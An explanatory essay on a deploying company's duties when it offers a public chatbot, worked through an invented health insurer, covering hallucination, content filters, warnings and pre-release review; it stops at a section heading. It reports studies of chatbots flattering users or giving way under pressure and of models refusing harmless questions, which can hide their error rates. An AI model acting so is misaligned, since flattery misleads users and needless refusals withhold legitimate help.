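# What companies owe the public when they deploy chatbots: warnings, user education and review beyond content filtering

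## How public chatbots work, who is behind them and what a content filter does

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Older chatbots followed a script in which a programmer had written the questions the program could recognise and the replies it could give. Most public chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Some, like ChatGPT, take questions on any subject. Others answer customers' questions about the services of a particular organisation, such as a bank or hospital. The deploying company is the one that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model.

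This example uses an invented health insurer and invented figures. The insurer's members can ask a chatbot whether their plan covers a scan, whether a treatment needs advance approval, or how to appeal a refused claim. They have 1,000,000 conversations with it a year. The insurer bought access to a language model from a developer, hired a software firm to connect the model to its plan documents, and put the chatbot on its website under its own name.

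### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The developer sets those probabilities by training the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to reply more helpfully, often using people's ratings of its answers.

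When a member types a question, the insurer's software sends it to the model along with standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and usually some passages that a search has found in the plan documents. The model continues all this as one text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that language models predict plausible continuations and do not retrieve verified facts. The model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, so readers can't judge whether a sentence is true by how fluent it is.

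### Where the errors come from

A hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or unsupported by its source. It would be natural to blame errors in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that pretraining produces hallucinations even from text without a single error. Their argument goes through a sorting task. Mix true statements and random false ones in equal parts, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of errors in what the model writes is then, roughly, at least twice its error rate at sorting:

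error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The bound holds when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are about right overall. Spelling follows patterns, so true and false statements are easy to sort and the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for a date absent from the training text the sorting is close to a coin toss. The sorting error rate is then about one half, and the bound, which is twice that rate, is close to one. In a simplified setting, the team also proves that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Like a birthday, the copayment for one plan in one year seems to follow little pattern that a model could learn.

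Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of the rest largely to the way developers score their models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

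An insurer whose members may book surgery based on a chatbot's answer has reason to set a high threshold for answering, though more questions will then go unanswered. In a test of one simple safeguard, four leading models each answered twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. The disagreement has less practical importance, because nobody would use a chatbot that avoided hallucination by answering "I don't know" to every question.

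Chatbots also make errors because information is missing or outdated. Training text stops at a cutoff date, so it would not include a change made to an insurance plan last month. Supplying current documents helps but does not prevent all errors. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of 950 conversations on legal, medical, research and coding questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The questions were deliberately hard and newer models have since replaced that one, so these rates should not be applied to an insurer's chatbot, but they show that search can leave many errors uncorrected.

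Insurance is also a difficult subject for chatbots. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) reports that even experts find coverage rules hard to apply to a particular case, and that many tools already in use have too little authoritative text to draw on and too much unreliable text. In *Introducing Axlerod* (2026), a chatbot for independent insurance agents answered 1,118 of 1,200 test queries correctly (93.18%). It was right about a policy's billing plan 99.3% of the time but found the right policy only 80.7% of the time, mostly because many customers share a name. An agent may notice that the wrong customer's policy is on the screen, but a member of the public asking about coverage has less to check the answer against.

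Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Fine-tuning is one source, since the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight newer models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of these conversations, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. The scenarios were designed to provoke sycophancy, so ordinary rates are probably lower.

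An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failures sharply, by 57 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made that model much colder. Replies that ignored or distorted what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in the conversations designed to test for this. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of the added coldness on four models, though Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules. This matters to the insurer because some members who insist that their plan must cover a treatment will also be frightened.

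### Right once, right every time

A chatbot usually chooses each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

That was in May 2025. Models have improved greatly since, but they still answer inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The paper also estimates how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each variant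 in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on this measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors fell at random, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but it did better because its errors cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half came from answers that varied between tries. So a member who doubts an answer and asks again may get a different one, or may get the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

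These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong and gave the models no tools. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which matters much more to an insurer if members can upload photographs of bills than if they can only type. People also made mistakes, with individual raters answering 90.8% of their questions correctly. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail that made the question different. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake with an insurance plan that has one unusual exclusion.

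### From developer to user

Several companies can be involved in producing a chatbot's answer. The developer trains the model and sells access to it. A software firm, or the deploying company's own staff, builds the product around the model, including the instructions, document search and screen. The deploying company decides whether to offer the product, to whom and for what purpose. The user typically sees only the deploying company's name. An insurer that deploys a chatbot, for example, cannot retrain the model, but it controls the documents and instructions and can decide not to launch.

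The EU's AI Act sorts these companies into legal roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control.

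Under the definition, the insurer can be the provider even though the software firm built the chatbot, because the insurer had it developed and runs it under its own name. It can also be the deployer, because it decides how to use the chatbot. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the similar example of an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use. It adds that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's system and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that merely switched on a vendor's finished product, under the vendor's name, would more likely be only a deployer. The distinction matters because the provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the Act.

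### What a content filter does

A content filter is any measure that blocks or refuses single inputs or outputs judged harmful. A public chatbot usually has more than one.

The first filter is in the model itself. During fine-tuning, the developer collects requests the model should decline, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon, and trains it to refuse them. The second is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller program that scores the user's message for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. A third can score the model's reply before the user receives it. Somebody has to choose a threshold for each category. If a message or reply scores above it, the software withholds it and shows a fixed text, or passes the user to a person or a helpline.

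Every threshold produces some errors. The following comparison of two settings uses invented figures and assumes that 1,000 of the insurer's 1,000,000 conversations contain something the filter should stop.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations blocked | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 9,990 | 999 |

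The strict setting wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that they make up more than nine in ten of those it blocks. The lenient setting makes a tenth as many of these mistakes but misses four times as much harm. The better setting depends on the category of content. Missing a message about suicide is far worse than missing an insult, and a health insurer's members have ordinary reasons to mention overdoses and intimate parts of the body.

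Wrongful refusals also occur in the strongest models. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, where every question was harmless, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, while the 13 models from OpenAI and Google never refused. Refusals can also make a model's error rate look lower, because a refusal contains no errors to count. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 31.5% of the prompts, had the lowest rate per response (2.15%) but the highest rate per package named (5.02%).

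A company can tune its filter carefully and still miss most of the errors described above, because a filter judges one message at a time and looks for certain kinds of harmful content. Some classifiers also read the earlier conversation, but they still decide only whether to let one message through. If an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a member that a scan needs no prior approval, the answer contains nothing violent or obscene, and only a comparison with the plan would reveal the error. The insurer can, and probably should, add a check that compares each answer with the plan text, but that check would also judge answers one at a time and would not detect that the chatbot had become more agreeable with each message.

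### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In the AI Act, systemic risk is a legal term for risks that stem from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it places the resulting duties on the model's provider. Researchers also use the term more loosely. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy a systemic risk to users' judgment because chatbots can give flattering answers to so many people.

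Systemic harm is closer to the looser sense. It comes from the pattern of use, over time or across many people, and can't be seen in any single output. It does not depend on the model's legal class. Suppose that in 2% of its conversations, again an invented figure, the insurer's chatbot tells a member that an appeal is unlikely to succeed when the prospects are good. It would give 20,000 such replies a year, and no filter would stop them because each reads like a cautious opinion.

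## Whether companies owe users a warning

An insurer that learned of those 20,000 discouraging replies could fix the chatbot, withdraw it, or keep it running and warn members that it may misjudge their appeals. There are several arguments that a company owes its users at least the warning. Because they rest on different premises, they support different warnings, and some support more than a warning.

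### Informed choice

In medical ethics, a doctor may operate on a patient who understands what the operation involves and agrees to it. The same reasoning applies to chatbots if people are entitled to decide which risks to take. They cannot decide about a risk they have never heard of, so the company that exposes them to it must tell them. On this view, a health plan member who relies on a chatbot's answer about a scan has chosen to risk a large bill only if they knew the answer might be wrong.

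The difficulty is how much a person's agreement covers. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that consent gives only limited justification, and perhaps even less where new technologies store and handle personal data. People agree to something under a particular description without agreeing to everything that follows from it, so a member who clicks "start chat" has not agreed to receive a false statement about prior approval.

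A longer description would not solve this. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They treat consent as communication in which one person waives particular rights or duties owed by another. It fails if the person does not understand what is at stake, however much text the company has published. Chatbot companies' terms of use often leave users without that understanding. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that Google has terms for Gemini's programming interface, broader terms for its programming interfaces generally, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, so users struggle to work out which apply to them.

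O'Neill thinks consent procedures serve mainly to prevent deception and coercion. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of the older idea that autonomous choices deserve respect in themselves, but finds her replacement inadequate. On either view, the insurer would owe members an explanation they can understand when they decide whether to rely on an answer. This argument assumes that members have an alternative to the chatbot. If the insurer has closed its telephone line, a warning doesn't give them a choice.

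### Unequal knowledge

An insurer can test its chatbot on thousands of questions, compare the answers with the plan documents and see which topics it gets wrong, while a member sees only a handful of answers, most of them right. Even *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), which argues that compulsory disclosure usually fails, accepts that it addresses a real problem: people have to make complex decisions they have rarely faced, while dealing with specialists who handle them every day.

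*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies the argument to the written reasoning that some models show before an answer, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Users who know this can decide how far to trust the reasoning, while others may find out only after a serious failure.

A company that knows more than its customers does not always have a duty to share what it knows. A shopkeeper does not have to tell customers that the shop next door is cheaper. The insurer is different because it invites members to rely on its answers about a contract it wrote.

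A duty to disclose only the risks a company knows about would also reward it for not looking for others. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes this incentive in tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injury. A company's test records can help an injured person prove that it knew of a risk, so the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. If companies owe users a warning because they know more than users do, they should therefore also have a duty to investigate risks.

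### False impressions

Companies also help create the mistaken beliefs that a warning would correct. The insurer puts its name on the chatbot, calls it a benefits assistant and lets it answer in confident, complete sentences. Members may reasonably conclude that the insurer has checked the chatbot's answers. Misleading people is wrong even when every statement is true, and someone who has caused a false belief has a stronger duty to correct it than a bystander does.

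This seems the most secure of the arguments, because it holds even if members would make the same decisions after learning the truth. It also sets a high standard for warnings, since a line of grey text that nobody notices leaves the false impression in place. The insurer might do better to avoid creating that impression, for instance by having the chatbot quote the plan clause that supports each answer.

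The related legal concept of misrepresentation covers false statements that lead people into contracts. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) reports that English lawyers are beginning to ask how it applies to chatbots, with a Canadian case against Air Canada as one reference point.

### Dangerous products and human rights

Manufacturers must warn about foreseeable dangers that people would not recognise for themselves. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's summary of American court-made law, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. The duty generally does not cover obvious dangers. A knife needs no label saying it is sharp, and labels that state the obvious may make people pay less attention to other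 labels. When a chatbot's false answer reads exactly like a true one, the danger is far from obvious.

It is less clear whether the legal duty covers chatbots. Ramakrishnan says the law has not settled whether AI models are "products", though a Florida federal court treated a chatbot as one in an early ruling in 2025. Product liability also deals mainly with injury to people and property, while a wrong answer about insurance usually costs money. In the insurer's case, the product-safety argument is therefore stronger as a moral analogy than as a statement of the law.

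The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a broader standard that is not legally binding. Under the principles, every company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, investigate its effects on people, act on the findings, track the results and communicate what it has done. A company that has caused harm should help to put it right. A health insurer's errors could affect the right to health, since a member who wrongly believes that a treatment is not covered may go without it. The principles call for investigation but do not prescribe a notice on a chatbot's screen, and an insurer that only warned users would fall well short of them.

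### Common knowledge

The objection that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes has some force against requiring the general warning "AI can make mistakes". But people can know a general rule without knowing that it applies to the case in front of them, as the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) illustrates.

Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre whose label, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air, warned never to mount it on a 16.5-inch rim. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the rim, so he believed that the rim was also 16 inches. It was 16.5 inches, and the tyre exploded. Similarly, a member who knows that chatbots make mistakes may not recognise one in an answer about a particular scan. The insurer should therefore focus its warning on what members could not already know, such as the topics on which its own tests found the most errors.

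### The record of mandatory disclosure

A more damaging objection is that disclosure rarely changes what people do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed studies of the disclosures that American law requires, including several in health care and insurance:

- In a study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for a fully informed decision.
- Researchers mailed patients an explanation of how health plans paid their doctors, then telephoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions.
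- Only 16% of people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, knew enough to choose between the traditional scheme and a managed-care plan.
- About one online shopper in 1,000 scrolled through the contract terms before agreeing. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words.

Part of the explanation is that a warning helps only members who notice it, read it, understand it, remember it at the right moment and are able to act on it. If each stage kept 70% of those who reached it, an invented figure, the warning would help only about 17% of members (0.7⁵).

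In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". This goes further than their own evidence. In their 2010 article, they call nutrition labels relatively successful because sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labelling became compulsory, although tastes may already have been changing. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

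Their criticism is also limited to standard statements that lawmakers write in advance for everyone, and they accept that information can help people decide. A message that appears beside an answer about surgery, with a number to call, differs from a page of loan terms, but it may still not work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews the research on chatbots and describes the evidence that warnings change behaviour as weak and mixed.

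If the only reason to warn users is to improve their decisions, a warning that doesn't improve them is pointless. The company would still have a duty to correct a false impression, but it would have to find a more effective way to do so. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful response and then what would help, which is sound advice for an insurer too.

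### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who had a conflict of interest because they gained from giving bad advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and figures.

The experimenters divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. They saw the jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high, and the estimators learned of this conflict in only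 one of them.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The estimators trusted the advice less, but they discounted it by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, while the suggestions rose by $4. Their average guess was close to the true average only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The increase in error was statistically significant, but the fall in earnings narrowly missed significance.

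The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth and discounting it could make their estimates worse. To avoid that problem, Cain and his colleagues ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of real houses. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

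Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, or they may feel entitled to mislead a listener who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Other laboratory results conflict. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that results favourable to disclosure often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

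A language model earns no money from its advice, so any moral licensing would happen among the people who run it. A manager might approve a chatbot that makes more errors because users were warned it could be wrong. This is a plausible guess, but the coin-jar study is only indirect evidence for it. The insurer does have a conflict of interest, because it saves money whenever a member abandons a good appeal. The argument from deception implies that hiding this conflict would be worse than disclosing it, but the study's estimators did best in the group with no conflict. The insurer could come closest to having no conflict by keeping the chatbot from advising members on whether to appeal.

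### Blame and lost benefits

Warnings can also move responsibility from companies to users. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* finds this shift in the terms of several AI companies, and users often accept the responsibility. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders who used chatbots for support put much of the responsibility on themselves. The paper argues that society cannot expect someone in need of help to judge reliably whether a problem is small enough for a chatbot. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, variously blamed the company, the model and the user, and disclaimers added to the confusion over who was responsible. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes mental health disclaimers as an escape clause that does little to stop the use they warn against.

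The objection is right about many disclaimers, but it does not justify withholding warnings. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that developers might use its findings to deny responsibility for misleading outputs, but still concludes that users are better off informed. A company can inform users without asking them to give up any claim against it. On Manson and O'Neill's account, a waiver has to be specific, so a member who reads that answers "may be wrong" has not waived a claim to correct information about a particular scan.

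The remaining worry is that warnings will frighten people away from useful help. Suppose that a share *p* of answers is wrong, and that a general warning leads members to disregard right and wrong answers equally often. For each wrong answer they disregard, they also lose

(1 − *p*) / *p*

right ones. If 5% of the insurer's answers are wrong (an invented figure), that is 19 right answers lost for each error avoided. The warning then does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer costs more than 19 times what a right answer is worth. On a topic where 30% of answers are wrong, the ratio falls to about 2.3.

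Specific warnings are therefore much easier to defend than general ones. They do even less harm if members can confirm an answer with a short call instead of giving up on it. A warning is of little use if people cannot follow it. *Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) mentions a propane heater with a label telling users never to come within five feet while it is running, an instruction that makes the heater hard to turn off.

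### Design out, guard, then warn

Product-safety engineers treat a warning as the last resort. Moore and Lewis explain that a manufacturer should first try to remove a hazard from the design, then guard against it if removing it would ruin the product, and rely on a warning only if it can do neither. A circular saw needs a blade, so the maker covers all of it except the part that cuts. A sticker telling users to keep their hands away would be a poor substitute. At the Martinez trial, an engineer for the tyre maker Goodrich accepted the reason for this order, which is that people may not see a warning but always encounter the design.

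The Restatement (Third) takes the same position in comment l, which says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." When a manufacturer can reasonably adopt a safer design, it must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk to a warning. In the Restatement's example, a worker loses his balance on a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor, despite large red letters telling him to keep away. Because he slipped, a warning could not have prevented the injury, but a guard might have.

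An adequate warning will still normally be enough if no reasonable alternative design exists. The Texas Supreme Court added that an injured person must show that the safety benefits of another design foreseeably outweigh its costs, including any loss of usefulness. In Martinez's case, a stronger steel wire at the edge of the tyre could have prevented the explosion. Competitors had adopted it by the early 1980s, and Goodrich followed in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured him. The court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, although nobody claimed that the warning was inadequate. The dissenting judges would have held that a clear warning, which Martinez could have followed, made the tyre reasonably safe.

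Some American courts still side with the dissenters. The previous Restatement, of 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. In *Hickerson v. Yamaha*, a federal appeals court applied that rule and held that an adequate warning defeated a jet ski design claim. Moore and Lewis criticise the court for overlooking South Carolina's later adoption of the newer test. By contrast, New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Obvious or known danger; design and safety device*, requires a supplier to use ordinary care to design out even an obvious risk if the supplier could expect people to fail to protect themselves.

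Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on the US Congress to require chatbot companies to design and test their products to prevent foreseeable harm to minors.

### Which faults the insurer may meet with a warning

The insurer should ask whether it can remove or catch each fault at a reasonable cost. If it cannot, it should ask whether a member who reads a warning could do anything about the fault, and how bad the result would be for a member who ignores the warning.

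| Fault | What the insurer should do | Is a warning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong copayment | Take the figure from the member's plan record instead of letting the model write it | No |
| Uses last year's plan | Replace the documents when the plan changes | Only during a short, known delay |
| Says that a scan needs no approval when it does | Check the answer against the approval list and send unclear cases to staff | No |
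| Gives way when a member insists | Change the instructions and retest in long conversations | No |
| Predicts that a good appeal will fail | Drop the feature and explain how and when to appeal | No |
| Cannot see the member's medical records | Say so, and name someone who can check | Yes |
| Occasionally misreads an unusual question | Restate the question and quote the plan clause | Yes, for the errors that remain |

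The approval error shows why a warning often fails to fix the problem. The member asked the chatbot whether the scan needed approval, and a notice to check the answer elsewhere leaves that question unanswered. The member may also owe the whole bill if the answer is wrong. If the insurer cannot build a reliable check, it should send every approval question to its staff.

An insurance chatbot's predictions about whether an appeal will succeed call for the strictest treatment. A member who gives up because of a wrong prediction never learns that the appeal would have succeeded, so complaints will not reveal the error, and the insurer saves money each time this happens. The chatbot can still give the deadline, the form and the stated reasons for the refusal.

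An insurer has good reason to warn members that its chatbot has no access to their medical records. Coverage may depend on a diagnosis that only the member's doctor has recorded, and giving the chatbot access to the records would create privacy risks. Members may well assume that the chatbot already has their whole file. If they know it doesn't, they can check with the doctor's office or the insurer's staff before booking.

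The insurer can sort its chatbot's faults this way only after finding them. Some faults, such as giving in to a member who keeps insisting, may not appear until several messages into a conversation.

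## Reviewing a chatbot before release

A deployment review examines how a chatbot will affect people in the setting where it will be used. The review starts before release and may lead the company to decide not to release the chatbot. A content filter cannot lead to that decision, because it only screens messages. If the company does release the chatbot, the review continues afterwards.

| | Content filter | Deployment review |
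|---|---|---|
| Unit | One message or reply | A setting and the people in it |
| Question | Does this contain prohibited content? | Who will use this, for what, instead of what, and who bears the errors? |
| Evidence | A classifier's score | Tests with users, records of past errors, the views of experts and affected people |
| Possible results | Pass, block, or refer to a person | Release, narrow, delay or refuse |

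Suppose that 30% of the insurer's conversations are about coverage and that the chatbot answers 2% of those wrongly. Both percentages are invented. Over a year, this produces

1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 6,000

wrong answers. None of them contains prohibited content, so even a perfect filter would let them all through. The insurer's managers might also be pleased with a chatbot that is right 98% of the time. They cannot tell whether 6,000 errors are tolerable until they know who receives them, what those members do next, and how often the telephone staff make the same mistakes.

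### Existing guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the setting and its risks), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). A companion profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks. A content filter mainly addresses three of them: information about weapons, violent or hateful content, and obscene or abusive content. The other nine include hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation, and "human-AI configuration", which covers overreliance on chatbots and emotional entanglement with them.

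ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published a similar standard, 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, in 2025. It gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* examines research proposals, not commercial products. Unlike the others, it must be completed before researchers in participating programmes receive any money.

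NIST is revising its 2023 framework, according to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The page still lists the July 2024 version of the generative AI profile. The ISO/IEC standard remains in its first edition.

### Describe the use and the likely misuse

A description such as "answers members' questions about their benefits" leaves out most of what reviewers need. NIST asks for the types of users and their expectations, the setting, the laws that apply, the limits of the system's knowledge, and the risks of using it beyond its intended purpose. ISO/IEC provides separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses, foreseeable misuse, and the places and languages the system will operate in.

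The insurer's members will type on a phone in a waiting room, get the name of their plan wrong and leave out details they think are unimportant. Some will ask whether a lump is serious, although the insurer built the chatbot to discuss coverage. Clinic receptionists may use it to check a patient's plan. A member may ask it to word a claim so that the insurer pays for something the plan excludes. Only the dishonest claim is misuse in the ordinary sense, but the insurer can foresee all these uses and should decide how the chatbot will respond to each.

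The description should also cover what the chatbot replaces. In *Manage*, its playbook for the framework, NIST warns that AI may not be the right solution to a business problem and suggests considering non-automated methods. NIST also notes in a footnote to its generative AI profile that harm assumes a baseline that the system makes worse.

Whether the insurer's chatbot is an improvement can depend on how accurate its telephone staff are. If staff would answer 1% of the same 300,000 coverage questions wrongly, they would make 3,000 errors, half as many as the chatbot. At an error rate of 3%, they would make 9,000, which is 3,000 more than the chatbot. Both rates are invented, and a real comparison would also count the members who get no answer because they give up waiting on the telephone. For copayments, a searchable table on the website might do better than either the staff or the chatbot.

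### List the people affected

Many of the people a chatbot affects never use it. If a parent asks an insurer's chatbot about a child's treatment, a wrong answer may affect the child. A clinic may treat a patient based on a wrong answer and go unpaid. If the insurer cuts its telephone staff because the chatbot handles most questions, members who cannot or will not use the chatbot will wait longer. ISO/IEC distinguishes the people a system affects directly from other interested parties, and NIST suggests consulting affected communities as well as users.

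Stanford's reviewers ask researchers whose interests a project represents and whose it excludes. Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation, describes a proposal for a tool to diagnose certain cancers. The discussion turned to insurance companies, which might use the tool to deny claims. A review that considered only the doctors who would use the tool, or only the accuracy of its diagnoses, could easily have missed this risk.

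Listing people separately also shows whether any group fares much worse than the average. NIST warns that language models may perform less well in languages other than English, and that people who wrongly trust them to work equally well for everyone could end up worse off than without them. Suppose that a tenth of the insurer's coverage questions are in other languages, and that the chatbot gets 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the English ones. The overall error rate would still be 2%, but the members who asked that tenth of the questions would receive 3,300 of the 6,000 wrong answers.

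### Set out the harms and their severity

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. To estimate both, it suggests looking at past uses of AI in similar settings, public reports of incidents, and comments from people outside the development team. The insurer could also read its own complaints and appeals files, which record what happened when staff gave members wrong answers.

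The following invented figures divide the 6,000 errors by type and assume that every member acts on the answer.

| Error | Answers a year | Average cost to the member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong copayment | 3,600 | $30 | $108,000 |
| Says that a treatment is covered when it is not | 1,500 | $1,200 | $1,800,000 |
| Says that a treatment is not covered when it is | 900 | May go without treatment | No meaningful dollar figure |

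The 900 members who wrongly believe that their plan excludes a treatment probably deserve attention first, because the mistake harms their health. A team that only counted errors would start with copayments, which account for 60% of the errors but less than 6% of the measurable cost. The insurer saves money when the chatbot's answers discourage members from seeking treatment or appealing, so someone outside the team responsible for its costs should judge how severe each harm is.

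Knowing which risks experienced panels find can help reviewers avoid overlooking whole categories of harm. In the AI proposals that Stanford's panels reviewed, the most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Errors by the tool came up in 34% of projects, and users misapplying or misinterpreting it in 23%. Stanford HAI found it more productive to examine a technology in its particular setting than on its own. These percentages describe university research, and an insurer reviewing a chatbot would probably rank errors and misunderstandings higher.

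### Test with real users

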